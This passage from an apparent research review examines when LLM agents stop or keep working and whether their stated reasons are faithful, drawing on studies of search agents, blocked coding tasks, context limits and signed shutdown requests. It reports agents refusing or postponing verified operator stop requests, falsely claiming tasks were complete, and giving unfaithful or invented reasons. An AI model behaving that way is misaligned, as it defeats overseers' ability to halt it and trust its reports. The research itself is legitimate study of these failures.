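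As the third agent shows, Δ can be negative even when an agent pays attention to useless results, because an agent that has found something useful may sensibly answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a second statistical model that separates the effect of the length of the current run of useless results from that of having an earlier useful result. Each further judgment that a result was useless lowered the unaided smaller models' chance of answering by 0.01 to 0.02. When the harness enforced a stop after five such judgments, each one raised the chance by 0.15 to 0.17.

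### What moved the stops

The experimenters then gave the agents more to go on. One prompt stated the budget of eight actions, kept a counter and warned that an unanswered question counts as wrong. Another stated a rule in words: after five useless results in a row, stop searching and answer from memory. A third condition showed the agent its running count of useless judgments. Finally, the harness enforced the rule by taking the search tool away after five useless judgments. The values of Δ were:

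| Model | Unaided | Budget stated | Rule stated | Count shown | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.15 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.08 | not run | +0.33 |

The last column is positive by construction, since the harness makes those stops, but enforcing the rule also raised success across the six schedules, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents mostly didn't stop sensibly on their own, but a simple program could do so using their written thoughts. When the harness searched those thoughts for statements that a result was useless, without asking a separate question, success stayed within a percentage point of the enforced rule for Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models.

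Stating the budget did get the smaller models to answer, but on a failing tool, 51–79% of their answers came on the final action. When the experimenters doubled the budget, the median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the agents made about twice as many tool calls with no gain in accuracy. Under the enforced rule, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen3 models answered at the sixth action with either budget. Doubling the budget is close to a counterfactual test, and it shows that the deadline determined when the agents stopped without the enforced rule.

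With its budget stated, Qwen3-32B was no more likely to answer at a given step if it had earlier found something useful than if it had not (Δ = 0.00). Its score on the older measure, late minus early, was +0.32, which would wrongly suggest that it stopped on the evidence. Zhang and colleagues had predicted a score near zero. The model answered around the sixth action. With sixteen actions, it answered one step later and made 46% more calls, again without any gain.

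Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. It answered unaided on 69 of 100 questions when the tool never worked. The experimenters had not saved most of its step-by-step judgments, so they instead compared how often it answered at the same step when the tool had failed from the start and when it had failed from the third result. Sonnet answered more often when the tool had failed from the start, by 12 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 18). Haiku's difference was −2 points. Enforcing the rule on the open models gave 8 to 19 points on this measure, so Sonnet's 12 is substantial. Even so, on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would take effect, unaided Sonnet searched until it ran out of actions.

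More written reasoning didn't produce the same result. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a permanently failing tool, up from 11%. But it also stopped too soon when the tool was about to recover, answering before it had received any real result on 47% of those questions, and its Δ was +0.01 with a wide interval. Its stops may follow the evidence when it is also told its budget, though that result comes from few decisions.

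The main finding has held up well. Zhang and colleagues had defined Δ after seeing earlier results, so they registered its predictions in advance and repeated the test on 300 new questions. All nineteen predictions held. The benefit of stopping after five failures is less robust, because in the main schedules a tool that has failed five times never recovers. When the experimenters made tools recover after exactly five failures, enforcing the rule lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B.

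### Coding tasks that need outside help

The agents could easily dismiss paragraphs about the wrong subject and could guess an answer at any time. Guessing doesn't help an agent that is locked out of a folder it needs to edit. For the benchmark ImpasseBench, described in *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and broke the environment around them in twelve ways. Six of these are persistent barriers that only someone with higher privileges can remove, such as a read-only source folder. Other faults clear on a retry or leave part of the work possible, so an agent that gives up at the first error also does badly. Each agent had 80 steps.

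Judging whether an agent stopped late requires knowing when it had seen enough evidence. Each fault has a hidden card listing the error messages, checks and recovery attempts that together establish it. A rule-based program compares every tool call and its output with the card and marks the first step, t*, at which the evidence is sufficient. If a folder is read-only, a refused edit counts only as first contact. The evidence is sufficient once the agent has also looked up who owns the file, or has tried and failed to change the permissions. If a software package is missing, an import error is first contact, and the evidence is sufficient after a failed attempt to install the package.

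Across eight models, 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier reached this step, on average at about step 7.5. The agents then made another 38.9 tool calls on average. Within ten steps of t*, 20.3% of the runs had ended, while 34.0% continued until they exhausted the budget (including runs the harness ended after three replies without a tool call). Two GPT-5.6 models never exhausted the budget and made 10 to 11 further calls, while at least 73% of Kimi K2.5's runs exhausted it.

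Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a human and told them to use it for persistent infrastructure faults. The share of runs that exhausted the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the number of calls after t* fell from 38.9 to 17.5. The agents still needed about 7.5 steps to collect the evidence, so the tool changed what they did once they had it.

However, t* is based on what the log contains. An agent can have a refused edit and a root-owned file in its history without concluding that it is stuck, and nobody asked these agents at that step whether they thought they were. The agents in ImpasseBench could therefore have persisted partly because they didn't infer from the evidence that they were stuck.

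An experiment that scores what the agent recognizes suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 64 terminal tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the real obstacle on 54 tasks (84.4%) but met the full standard for declining on 26 (40.6%). That standard requires the agent to decline for the correct reason, by its own action, and without inventing a result. Some of the gap may therefore come from invented results or wrong reasons rather than from persistence.

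Requiring the agent itself to decline mattered in one condition, where the harness wrote the file that announces an abandoned task. A scorer that ignored authorship would have credited the agent with 53 of the 64 tasks, although it had written none of those files. The same team also searched automatically for harness changes that make the agent decline correctly. On the terminal tasks used for the search, the score rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. On separate retail tasks, the harness chosen this way did not improve results on new blocked tasks, and success on new feasible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. Each task was run only once, but the drop is large enough to suggest that pushing an agent to stop can do harm if its stops don't track the evidence.

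### Forecasts of failure

Researchers can also ask an agent to forecast its whole run rather than judge its latest result. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repair and warehouse management. They then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more it would need to spend, or whether finishing had become impossible. Ending each run at the first forecast of "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have cut off some runs that were going to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

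So the models could produce a useful warning, but it played no part in the original runs. This mismatch between forecast and behavior is weaker than the one in the search experiment, because the acting agent had no budget limit and the forecast was about finishing within one. An agent can expect to exceed 2,500 tokens and keep working on a puzzle without contradiction, unless it has been told to stop at that point.

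The forecasts were also too optimistic. In failed runs, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The savings were largest in warehouse management and software repair and close to zero on the search questions, where runs usually ended before any warning.

Acting on an informative judgment can even make things worse. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) had a small decision model advise a terminal agent at set moments, such as when commands kept failing or the agent tried to finish. The advice raised the cost per attempt by 19% and did not change the pass rate, which stayed at 73.0%. When the agent tried to finish, the adviser was fairly good at ranking runs by how likely they were to pass. But on average it estimated a 50% chance that the work was complete, while 87% of those runs passed, so it kept requesting checks of work that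 was already correct. It could also abandon hopeless runs but never did. The enforced search rule had an easier job because its signal was almost always right when a tool was failing, and the signal triggered a stop.

### Knowing and doing in simpler tasks

Researchers say a model has a knowing-doing gap when it has the knowledge to make the right choice but makes another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google. The model had to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown payoffs. A standard strategy for this task scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the button is tried, which encourages trying neglected buttons. The model had to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and press a button.

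Gemma2's calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 64% for the second figure). If the calculation counts as the model's reason for its choice, that reason is unfaithful whenever the model presses a different button. The poker players in the previous section made a similar mistake when they wrote down a rule and then misapplied it. Gemma2 is an old and fairly small model, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

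Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, looked inside models to find where their judgments about needing a tool diverge from their decisions to use it. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten tries without it. Four open models could then use a calculator on arithmetic problems. On 26.5–54.0% of the problems, they either called it without needing it or needed it and didn't call it.

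The researchers then trained two probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. One predicted whether the question needed the tool, and the other predicted whether the model would call it. Each probe learned a direction in activation space, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular at the point where the model picks its next word. In most mismatches, the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed, often with high confidence, but the model did the opposite. Forcing the model to follow the first probe's predictions removed 35–77% of the mismatches on new questions.

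It is less clear that the models knew anything in the ordinary sense. Cheng and colleagues trained the first probe on the correct labels, and a long multiplication looks harder than a short sum. The probe could have picked up that difference from a model's activations even if the model had no view of its own limits. Consistent with this, the probe did worse on factual questions, whose difficulty is hard to tell from their wording. The agents in the search experiment at least stated their judgment in words.

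### Rival readings

Agents might continue after five useless results because they expect the sixth to be better. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing three models' estimates of their chances if they continued with their estimates if they answered now. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it kept using a failing tool, so this could explain its behavior. It doesn't explain the other two models, which usually continued even when their own estimates favored answering. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such decision points, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. The optimism reported in BAGEN suggests that overoptimism matters more on long tasks, where failure is harder to predict.

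Agents might also keep searching because they assume they are expected to finish the task. The original prompt in the search experiment never said that agents could answer without evidence, so an agent might reasonably have thought it couldn't. Explicit permission to answer from memory made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but indiscriminately. When the tool recovered after three failures, the model had answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. The experimenters also added a working backup tool, so agents could leave the broken one without giving up. Both Qwen3 models usually switched after the first bad result, which is reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B had switched by its fourth action on only 17% of questions. None of the four models became clearly more likely to leave as useless results accumulated.

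ImpasseBench gives the duty reading more support. Its basic version let agents end a task and mark the work as unverified, yet many did so only after dozens of further calls or not at all. Adding a tool for handing over the task, with an instruction to use it, changed this drastically. The agents did not simply become quicker to quit, since success on unbroken tasks moved by at most four percentage points for any model, and only ten runs gave up with nothing saved on a fault that would have cleared. Several models therefore seem to have kept going partly because they lacked an acceptable way to stop. The experiment can't separate the effect of having the tool from that of being told to use it. It also doesn't explain why Qwen3-Coder-30B handed over in only 19.7% of blocked runs.

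Chen and colleagues tested whether that model's trouble came from failing to connect scattered observations. They set the harness to detect a complete pattern of evidence and then add a short reminder to review what work was still possible, along with a partly filled-in handover form. On new tasks, handovers rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. Showing the search agents their running count had no comparable effect. The form may have made the difference because it gave the agent a ready-made way to stop, whereas a count only adds a number to the history.

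An agent's past actions may also distort its judgment. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) attributes persistence in research agents to inertia bias, a loss of objectivity toward their own action history. In the search experiment, models judged results on a copy of that same history and were almost always right, so distorted judgment can't explain why they continued there. Real failures are usually harder to recognize than an off-topic paragraph. When Zhang and colleagues used pages on the right topic with the key facts removed, the models called them useless only 76–97% of the time. Yet even after judging five pages in a row useless, they stopped to answer on just 5–21% of questions.

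An agent could also repeat an action out of inertia, whatever its judgment about stopping. When Schmied and colleagues filled a model's history with repetitions of one action, the smallest Gemma2 model chose that action again 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest did so 14% of the time. An agent's history after seven searches is similarly repetitive, so a small model may search again mainly because it has been searching. None of the stopping experiments isolates this effect, which would require comparing histories with the same evidence but different numbers of past searches.

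### When a gap makes a stated reason unfaithful

A judgment that does not drive stopping is not necessarily an unfaithful reason, because the agent may never have given it as a reason. In the search experiment, an agent typically writes that a result is irrelevant and sends another query. If that text gives a reason for continuing, it is that the agent still lacks the answer. This reason could well be faithful, and the negative Δ is consistent with it, since agents were somewhat more likely to answer once they had found something useful. The agents failed to treat a string of useless results as a sign that the tool was broken, but their logs are not misleading about this unless the agents wrote that they had done so.

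The first section's hypothetical agent, which stops on its last permitted action and blames useless results, is a different case. When told their budget, the smaller models were no more likely to answer after a longer streak of useless results than after a shorter one at the same step, and when allowed sixteen actions they typically waited for the sixteenth. If they blamed useless results for such stops, they would usually be right that the results were useless but wrong that this was why they stopped. How often agents give this explanation is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues labeled what the agents wrote about each result, not the reasons they gave for stopping. Δ is also an average over hundreds of runs, so it can cast doubt on an explanation but can't prove it wrong for a particular run.

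The handover forms in ImpasseBench contain reasons for stopping. In 99.7% of the 3,149 forms that a judge model rated, the agent fully described the barrier. The barrier probably did influence the decision to stop, because agents rarely abandoned tasks that they could still complete. But agents without the handover tool often carried on to the limit when they faced the same barriers. Whether agents stopped in good time depended on both the barrier and having the tool with its instruction, so a form that cites only the read-only folder leaves out the effect of the tool and its instruction.

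## Experiments that change the fact a reason cites

Comparing an agent's conclusions with the point at which it stopped tests its stated reasons only indirectly. A more direct test is to change the fact that a reason cites. If an agent stops because its task is done, its decision should change when the task isn't done and stay much the same when other things change. Researchers have run roughly this kind of test on four reasons that agents give for stopping or continuing: the task is done, the context window is nearly full, a request to stop looks fake, and the agent is tired or others have already stopped. None of these tests changes only the cited fact, so other changes may also explain the results.

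### "The task is done"

To check a claim that a task is finished, experimenters need an independent record of whether it is. Wang and colleagues got theirs from the simulated telecom help desk, where agents had to end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. For each message, the researchers replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and worked out the true stage before looking at the tag.

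GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged 91–99% of messages correctly before they had changed anything, only 6–12% between their first change and completing the task, and 87–89% afterward. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags in that period named a stage the agent had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early.

Some newer models made the opposite mistake and kept reporting an earlier stage after the task was complete. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 were right 74–100% of the time mid-task but only 48–64% of the time after completion. (GPT-6 Astra's figures ignore a formatting error that would have made all its tags count as wrong.) Except in tasks that end with a transfer to a human, these models almost always reported an earlier stage until the customer said something that suggested the problem was solved. Their claims of completion may therefore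 depend more on the customer's words than on the state of the system, though nobody varied those words separately.

The same team then changed an agent's situation while leaving its task unfinished. In these scripted conversations, the agent had done the first of two steps, such as moving a meeting but not yet notifying the participants. To change the situation, the team removed the tool for the second step and added a field stating that another system would handle it. Across nine models, the share of replies that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%.

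This increase arose partly because the models reported their progress more often, in 75.8% of replies instead of 30.7%. False claims of completion also grew from about a fifth of the reports before the change to 85% after it. If that share had stayed at a fifth, the extra reporting would have raised false claims to only about 15% of replies.

The experiment can't attribute the increase to either change, because it made both at once. Let y₀₀ be the rate of false claims when the agent has both the tool and the responsibility for the second step, y₁₀ the rate when it loses only the tool, y₀₁ when it loses only the responsibility, and y₁₁ when it loses both. Then

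y₁₁ − y₀₀ = (y₁₀ − y₀₀) + (y₀₁ − y₀₀) + (y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀)

The three terms on the right are the effect of losing the tool, the effect of losing the responsibility, and any extra effect of losing both together. The experiment measured only y₀₀ and y₁₁, which differ by 58.2 points, so any one of the three terms could account for the whole difference.

A follow-up with eight models tested every combination of these two changes and a third, whether the latest feedback sounded positive or reported a problem. Removing the tool and reassigning the step each led to more reports and more false claims of completion. Removing the tool did so in every model and every wording. Removing the tool also produced more correct reports, so part of its effect was to make the agent report when it could no longer act. The effect of the feedback varied by model.

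Even a perfectly separated experiment would not show what an agent means when it reports completion. Wang and colleagues point out that it may mean that nothing is left for it to do. In that case the claim is true in the altered version, and losing the tool or the responsibility should produce it. An agent that then stopped "because the task is done" would be giving a faithful reason in misleading words. If the agent means that the user's whole task is done, the claim is false. It also can't be the full explanation, because the task was equally unfinished in both versions and the agent usually claimed completion in only one.

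Asking again didn't settle this, because the repeated question had the same ambiguity as the original. The experimenters repeated it for a separate set of mid-task replies in which six models had wrongly reported completion, and all 820 answers reported completion again. Deleting the earlier wrong tag from the history made at most 0.6% of any model's answers correct, so the models weren't just staying consistent with what they had already written. A question about the second step, such as whether the participants had received their notices, would have been more informative.

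False claims of completion were much rarer when the models worked through whole tasks. They ended 1.6% of runs under a rule that stopped a run when the model reported completion. The 64.4% applies to agents that have just lost their next step. That situation may be common in systems that divide work among several agents, but it isn't typical of an agent working alone.

### "I am running out of room"

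In 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed it was near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this context anxiety. Nolan (2025) reports in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. Anthropic also describes models that wrap up early when they believe they are near their limit, and lists clearing the context window entirely as a response.

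Cognition's remedy works as a counterfactual test. Cognition switched on a mode with a window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, the size of the normal window. The model appeared to have five times as much room as before, though its usable room had not grown, and the shortcuts disappeared. Its behavior followed the apparent room, so "I am running out of room" would have been false about the room but faithful to what drove the behavior. The evidence is informal. Cognition's account, as Nolan reports it, gives no counts, and the long-window mode may have differed from the normal one in other ways.

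*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied the same worry with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the experimenters could calculate how long a complete answer had to be. Six models had to write out every move for stacks of two to twelve disks. Judge models then searched the six models' reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write.

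The share of failures that Igbinedion and colleagues attributed to this worry varied widely:

| Model | Failures attributed to the worry |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5, the model that troubled Cognition, ranks near the bottom. Perhaps its problem shows up mainly in long agent runs.

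Models overestimated token needs by about 24% when they expressed the worry and underestimated them by 19% when they didn't. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when models expressed the worry. Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that overestimating the length of a task leads models to give up on it.

The measurements support a weaker conclusion. The researchers showed each model its finished answer and asked how many tokens it contained, so the 24% figure describes how models count existing text. The same bias may affect how long a model expects its answer to be when it decides whether to attempt the puzzle, but the experiment didn't measure that expectation.

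The worry was also sometimes correct. Igbinedion and colleagues chose puzzles that were meant to fit within every model's output limit. But by their own figures, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves for twelve disks take roughly 102,000 tokens, and both Claude models had a limit of 64,000. The answer for ten disks takes about 26,000 tokens, which fits easily. The judge models' mistakes add further noise, since they flagged the worry in about a fifth of the texts that human readers considered free of it.

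An attempt to train the worry away gives better evidence about what it was doing. The experimenters trained GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning from correct solutions that didn't express it, using only even numbers of disks, and tested the model on odd numbers:

| Disks | Worry before | Worry after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
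| 7 | 63% | 34% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

A seven-disk solution takes only about 1,700 tokens, so the worry was plainly unfounded there. Yet when training cut the worry almost in half, the model solved just one more puzzle out of thirty. In most cases where the model expressed the worry, it would probably have failed anyway. The training could also have taught the model to stop mentioning the worry without changing much else.

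The term "context anxiety" can also describe behavior that doesn't depend on a false belief about the remaining room. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), four models decided when to replace parts of their history with summaries. The harness showed them how much of their context budget they had used and told them to consider summarizing only at 85%. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 first summarized at a median of about 84% with that instruction and 29% without it. With a budget of 256,000, DeepSeek V4 Pro first summarized at 83% with the instruction and 40% without it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost never summarized with the instruction, but without it started at a median of 16% with the 128,000-token budget.

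Devoto and colleagues call this early summarizing context anxiety too. But the models had a running display of the space they had used, so they probably didn't start early because they misread how much was left. They may have overestimated how much the rest of the task would need, or learned a habit. Kimi K3's developers penalized overly long runs during training, which may have taught the model to save tokens even when it had plenty. If a model with this habit said at 29% that it was running out of room, the explanation would be false, and the habit would be the real cause. The experiment recorded when the models summarized but not the reasons they gave.

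Opus 5.5 also tended to stop when it really was short of room. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it usually responded to the first warning by answering and ending the task, although it could have made room by summarizing. "I am running out of room" would then be true and might be faithful, but it wouldn't be a good reason to stop. At small budgets, Opus scored lower when it managed its own context than when the harness summarized for it.

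An agent that says it is stopping because it is short of room may sincerely hold a false belief or may be making an excuse. Changing how much room it appears to have can help distinguish the two. If the belief drives the decision, an agent that sees more room should keep working, as Sonnet 4.5 did for Cognition. If the reason is an excuse, the agent should still stop, perhaps with a new explanation such as the task being too complex. Asking the agent for an estimate when nothing depends on it can help show whether the belief is sincere, but not whether it drives the decision, because an agent may truly believe it is short of room and stop for some other reason. The 24% overestimate is therefore mainly evidence that the belief was sincere, while Cognition's remedy is evidence that the belief affected the decision.

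### "This request to stop may not be genuine"

Agents sometimes say they kept working because a request to stop looked fake. This concern is sensible because agents read web pages and files that anyone might have written. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by adding stop requests to recorded runs. Each request had a valid cryptographic signature from a trusted operator. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask the harness to check the signature.

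They tested seven models with six different requests at ten random points in each run, for a total of 63,000 tests. The runs came from SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). Agents rarely disobeyed. The rates of non-compliance were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. A judge model then assigned one stated reason to each non-compliant response:

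| What the agent said | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no reason | 9.1% | 23.9% | 52.1% |
| Doubted that the request was genuine | 20.7% | 38.6% | 7.8% |
| Put the task ahead of the request | 25.8% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Said the work was almost done | 8.0% | 5.4% | 14.4% |
| Accepted the request but chose "postpone" | 18.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Took the request as a deadline to meet | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
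| Gave some other reason | 17.1% | 9.3% | 7.8% |

In about half of the SWE-bench cases, the agent stated no reason, so there was none to test. The agents that accepted the request but chose to postpone may have picked the wrong command. The last row includes agents that said the signature check had failed. This was the stated reason in 4.7% of the SWE-chat cases and a smaller share of the others. It was always false, since every signature was valid, but the labels don't show whether it was a mistake or an excuse.

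Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues ran the six requests as plain text, with no way to verify them. Non-compliance was generally much higher without the check. On Terminal-Bench 2, it fell from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen 3.8 27B once the check was added, and from 23.0% to zero for Fable 5.

Several other things differed between these conditions. The earlier runs used one random point per task and request instead of ten. They named no trusted operator, and their requests lacked the reminder that the agent could verify a signed operator directive. The scoring differed too. A reply that registered no decision counted as non-compliant in the earlier runs, but the later runs put a reply with neither a decision nor further task work in a separate category. The stop rates that Biyani and colleagues report make it possible to remove this last difference by counting every reply that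 didn't register a stop. On Terminal-Bench 2, this gives:

| Model | No check: did not stop | With check: reported non-compliance | With check: did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 26.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
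| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement remains, but Qwen's is much smaller, and DeepSeek failed to stop far more often with the check than without it. The more complicated reply format may be partly responsible, since a reply that broke the format wasn't recorded as a decision. On SWE-bench, every model improved by the same count except Grok, which always stopped in both conditions.

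The improvement may not have come from agents resolving their doubts. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.6-Sol nearly always stopped, though it obtained a successful verification in only 6.9% of its responses. The reminder that the request was a signed directive may have been enough to make models like this stop. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to add the named operator, the reminder and the check one at a time.

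Few of the agents that called a request suspicious used the check, and most of those that did on Terminal-Bench 2 were Qwen. This suggests that doubt wasn't why they continued, because they could have found out whether the request was real with one command. The evidence isn't conclusive, since an agent that is already sure a message is fake may see no point in checking it. Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of Terminal-Bench 2 responses after a successful check and 28.7% of the rest. The gap is large, but verification may not have caused it, because Qwen chose when to check and may have done so mostly when it was already inclined to comply.

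Doubt about the request's origin poorly explains why some agents continued after a successful check. These agents accounted for 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench 2. In one case, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it on the grounds that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-chat, about four fifths of these agents postponed, and most of the others refused outright. Agents can also acknowledge a request without obeying it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports a small trial in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini agents acknowledged a halt message in the conversation in all 20 runs and kept working in every one.

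Because the requests arrived at random points, the experiment also varied how close the agent was to finishing. On SWE-bench, no agent in the first three tenths of a run justified continuing by saying it was nearly finished. In the last two tenths, 0.2–0.4% of all responses gave that reason. Overall non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth to 1.2% in the last, so being nearly finished may have made some agents continue. But non-compliant responses with no justification rose more than those that gave this reason, from 0.05% to 0.77%. Either being nearly finished influenced more agents than mentioned it, or something else that changes late in a run, such as the length of the history, made them less likely to stop.

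### "I am tired" and "the others stopped too"

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either wait or eat its marshmallow and end the run. An agent that waited through all 20 received two marshmallows.

The experimenters varied four things in every combination. Some agents saw what other agents in the same situation had recently done, while the rest were isolated. Prompts could assign an agent an age (child, adult or senior) and an attitude to marshmallows, from neutral to craving. A tool that let the agent ask itself questions was either optional or compulsory. Eight models, most of them old by current standards, completed 84,540 runs, and 14,025 of these ended early. Another model sorted the agent's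 last thought before eating into one of seven kinds of reason, and two human readers largely agreed with its labels.

To measure how each condition affected the decision, Bogdanov and colleagues used a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Let h(t) be the chance that an agent eats at step t if it has waited until then. Their model is

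log( h(t) / (1 − h(t)) ) = αₜ + β·x

where αₜ captures how the risk changes from step to step, x describes the conditions, and β their effects. Raising e to the power of an effect gives an odds ratio, which is 1 if the condition makes no difference. For isolation, the odds ratio was 0.99, with no statistically detectable effect. About 82% of agents waited to the end when isolated and 83% when they could see others.

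The reasons changed much more. Among agents that could see others, 5.0% of those that ate cited the others' behavior, while no isolated agent did. Isolated agents cited fatigue or boredom more often (13.4% of cases, compared with 7.7%).

Part of this difference is built into the design, because an isolated agent has nobody to cite. Adding a reason also lowers the combined share of the old ones. If they had all fallen in proportion, fatigue would have dropped only from 13.4% to about 12.7%. It actually fell by 5.7 points, close to the 5.0 points that the others' behavior gained. Many agents that would have cited fatigue when alone may therefore have cited the others when they could see them, and would have eaten in either case. The experiment can't confirm this because it doesn't follow the same run under both conditions.

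Other agents may have had an influence even though the rates of eating were nearly equal. Most of them waited, so seeing them could have persuaded some agents to wait and others to eat, with the two effects canceling out. The number of agents that cited others was also small, less than one in a hundred of the runs in which others were visible. A better test would show one group of agents that everyone else had eaten and another that everyone else was waiting.

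Fatigue is a stranger reason, because a model doesn't wear out between steps. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the way people talk about self-control, or that fatigue is the natural thing to mention after a long wait. Fatigue accounted for more of the reasons late in the run, reaching 19.7% in the last steps. The reason could still reflect something real if "tired" loosely meant that the wait or the history had grown long. But isolated agents cited fatigue almost twice as often as the others, even though they waited no longer on average and had less to read, since their history contained no reports about other agents. This suggests that the wording depended on which explanations were available.

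The assigned ages changed both the reasons and the decisions. The odds of eating the marshmallow at any step were 8.65 times as high for agents playing children, and 5.60 times as high for agents playing seniors, as for those playing adults. Agents playing children mostly cited impulse or craving. Those playing seniors cited costs and benefits in 63.8% of cases, but every age faced the same choice between one marshmallow now and two later, so the payoffs alone can't explain why they ate more often than agents playing adults. The assigned age may have changed how the models weighed those payoffs, and the labels don't show how often the agents mentioned their age.

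## Measurements of when a model has settled its answer or its decision

Within a single step, a reasoning model repeatedly decides whether to stop, because after each sentence of its reasoning it either writes another or ends its thinking. When it writes "let me double-check", it is giving a reason to go on. Researchers have tried to measure whether the answer was already settled at such moments. They cut the reasoning short and force an answer, read the probability that the model will end its thinking, or train a probe on its activations. Even if the answer was settled, none of these measurements is enough to show that the stated doubt was false.

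### Forcing an answer early

A typical experiment goes like this:

1. Let the model reason to the end and record its final answer.
2. Cut the reasoning at a series of points, such as the end of each paragraph.
3. At each cut, add a short text that makes the model answer at once.
4. Find the first cut at which the forced answer matches the final one.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* with five open reasoning models on hard mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first match.

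Using the first match as the criterion can make a model seem to settle its answer earlier than it did. Suppose the forced answers at ten evenly spaced cuts are 12, 7, 7, 9, 7, 12, 12, 12, 12 and 12, and the final answer is 12. By the first match, 90% of the reasoning came after the model had its answer. But the forced answer kept changing until the sixth cut, and only 40% of the reasoning came after that. An early match can also happen by chance, since a blind guess on a question with four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time.

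*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter rule for written arithmetic, counting a correct answer as settled only if every later forced answer is also correct. By that rule, models settled near the end of their reasoning, though they could often answer correctly before writing any of it.

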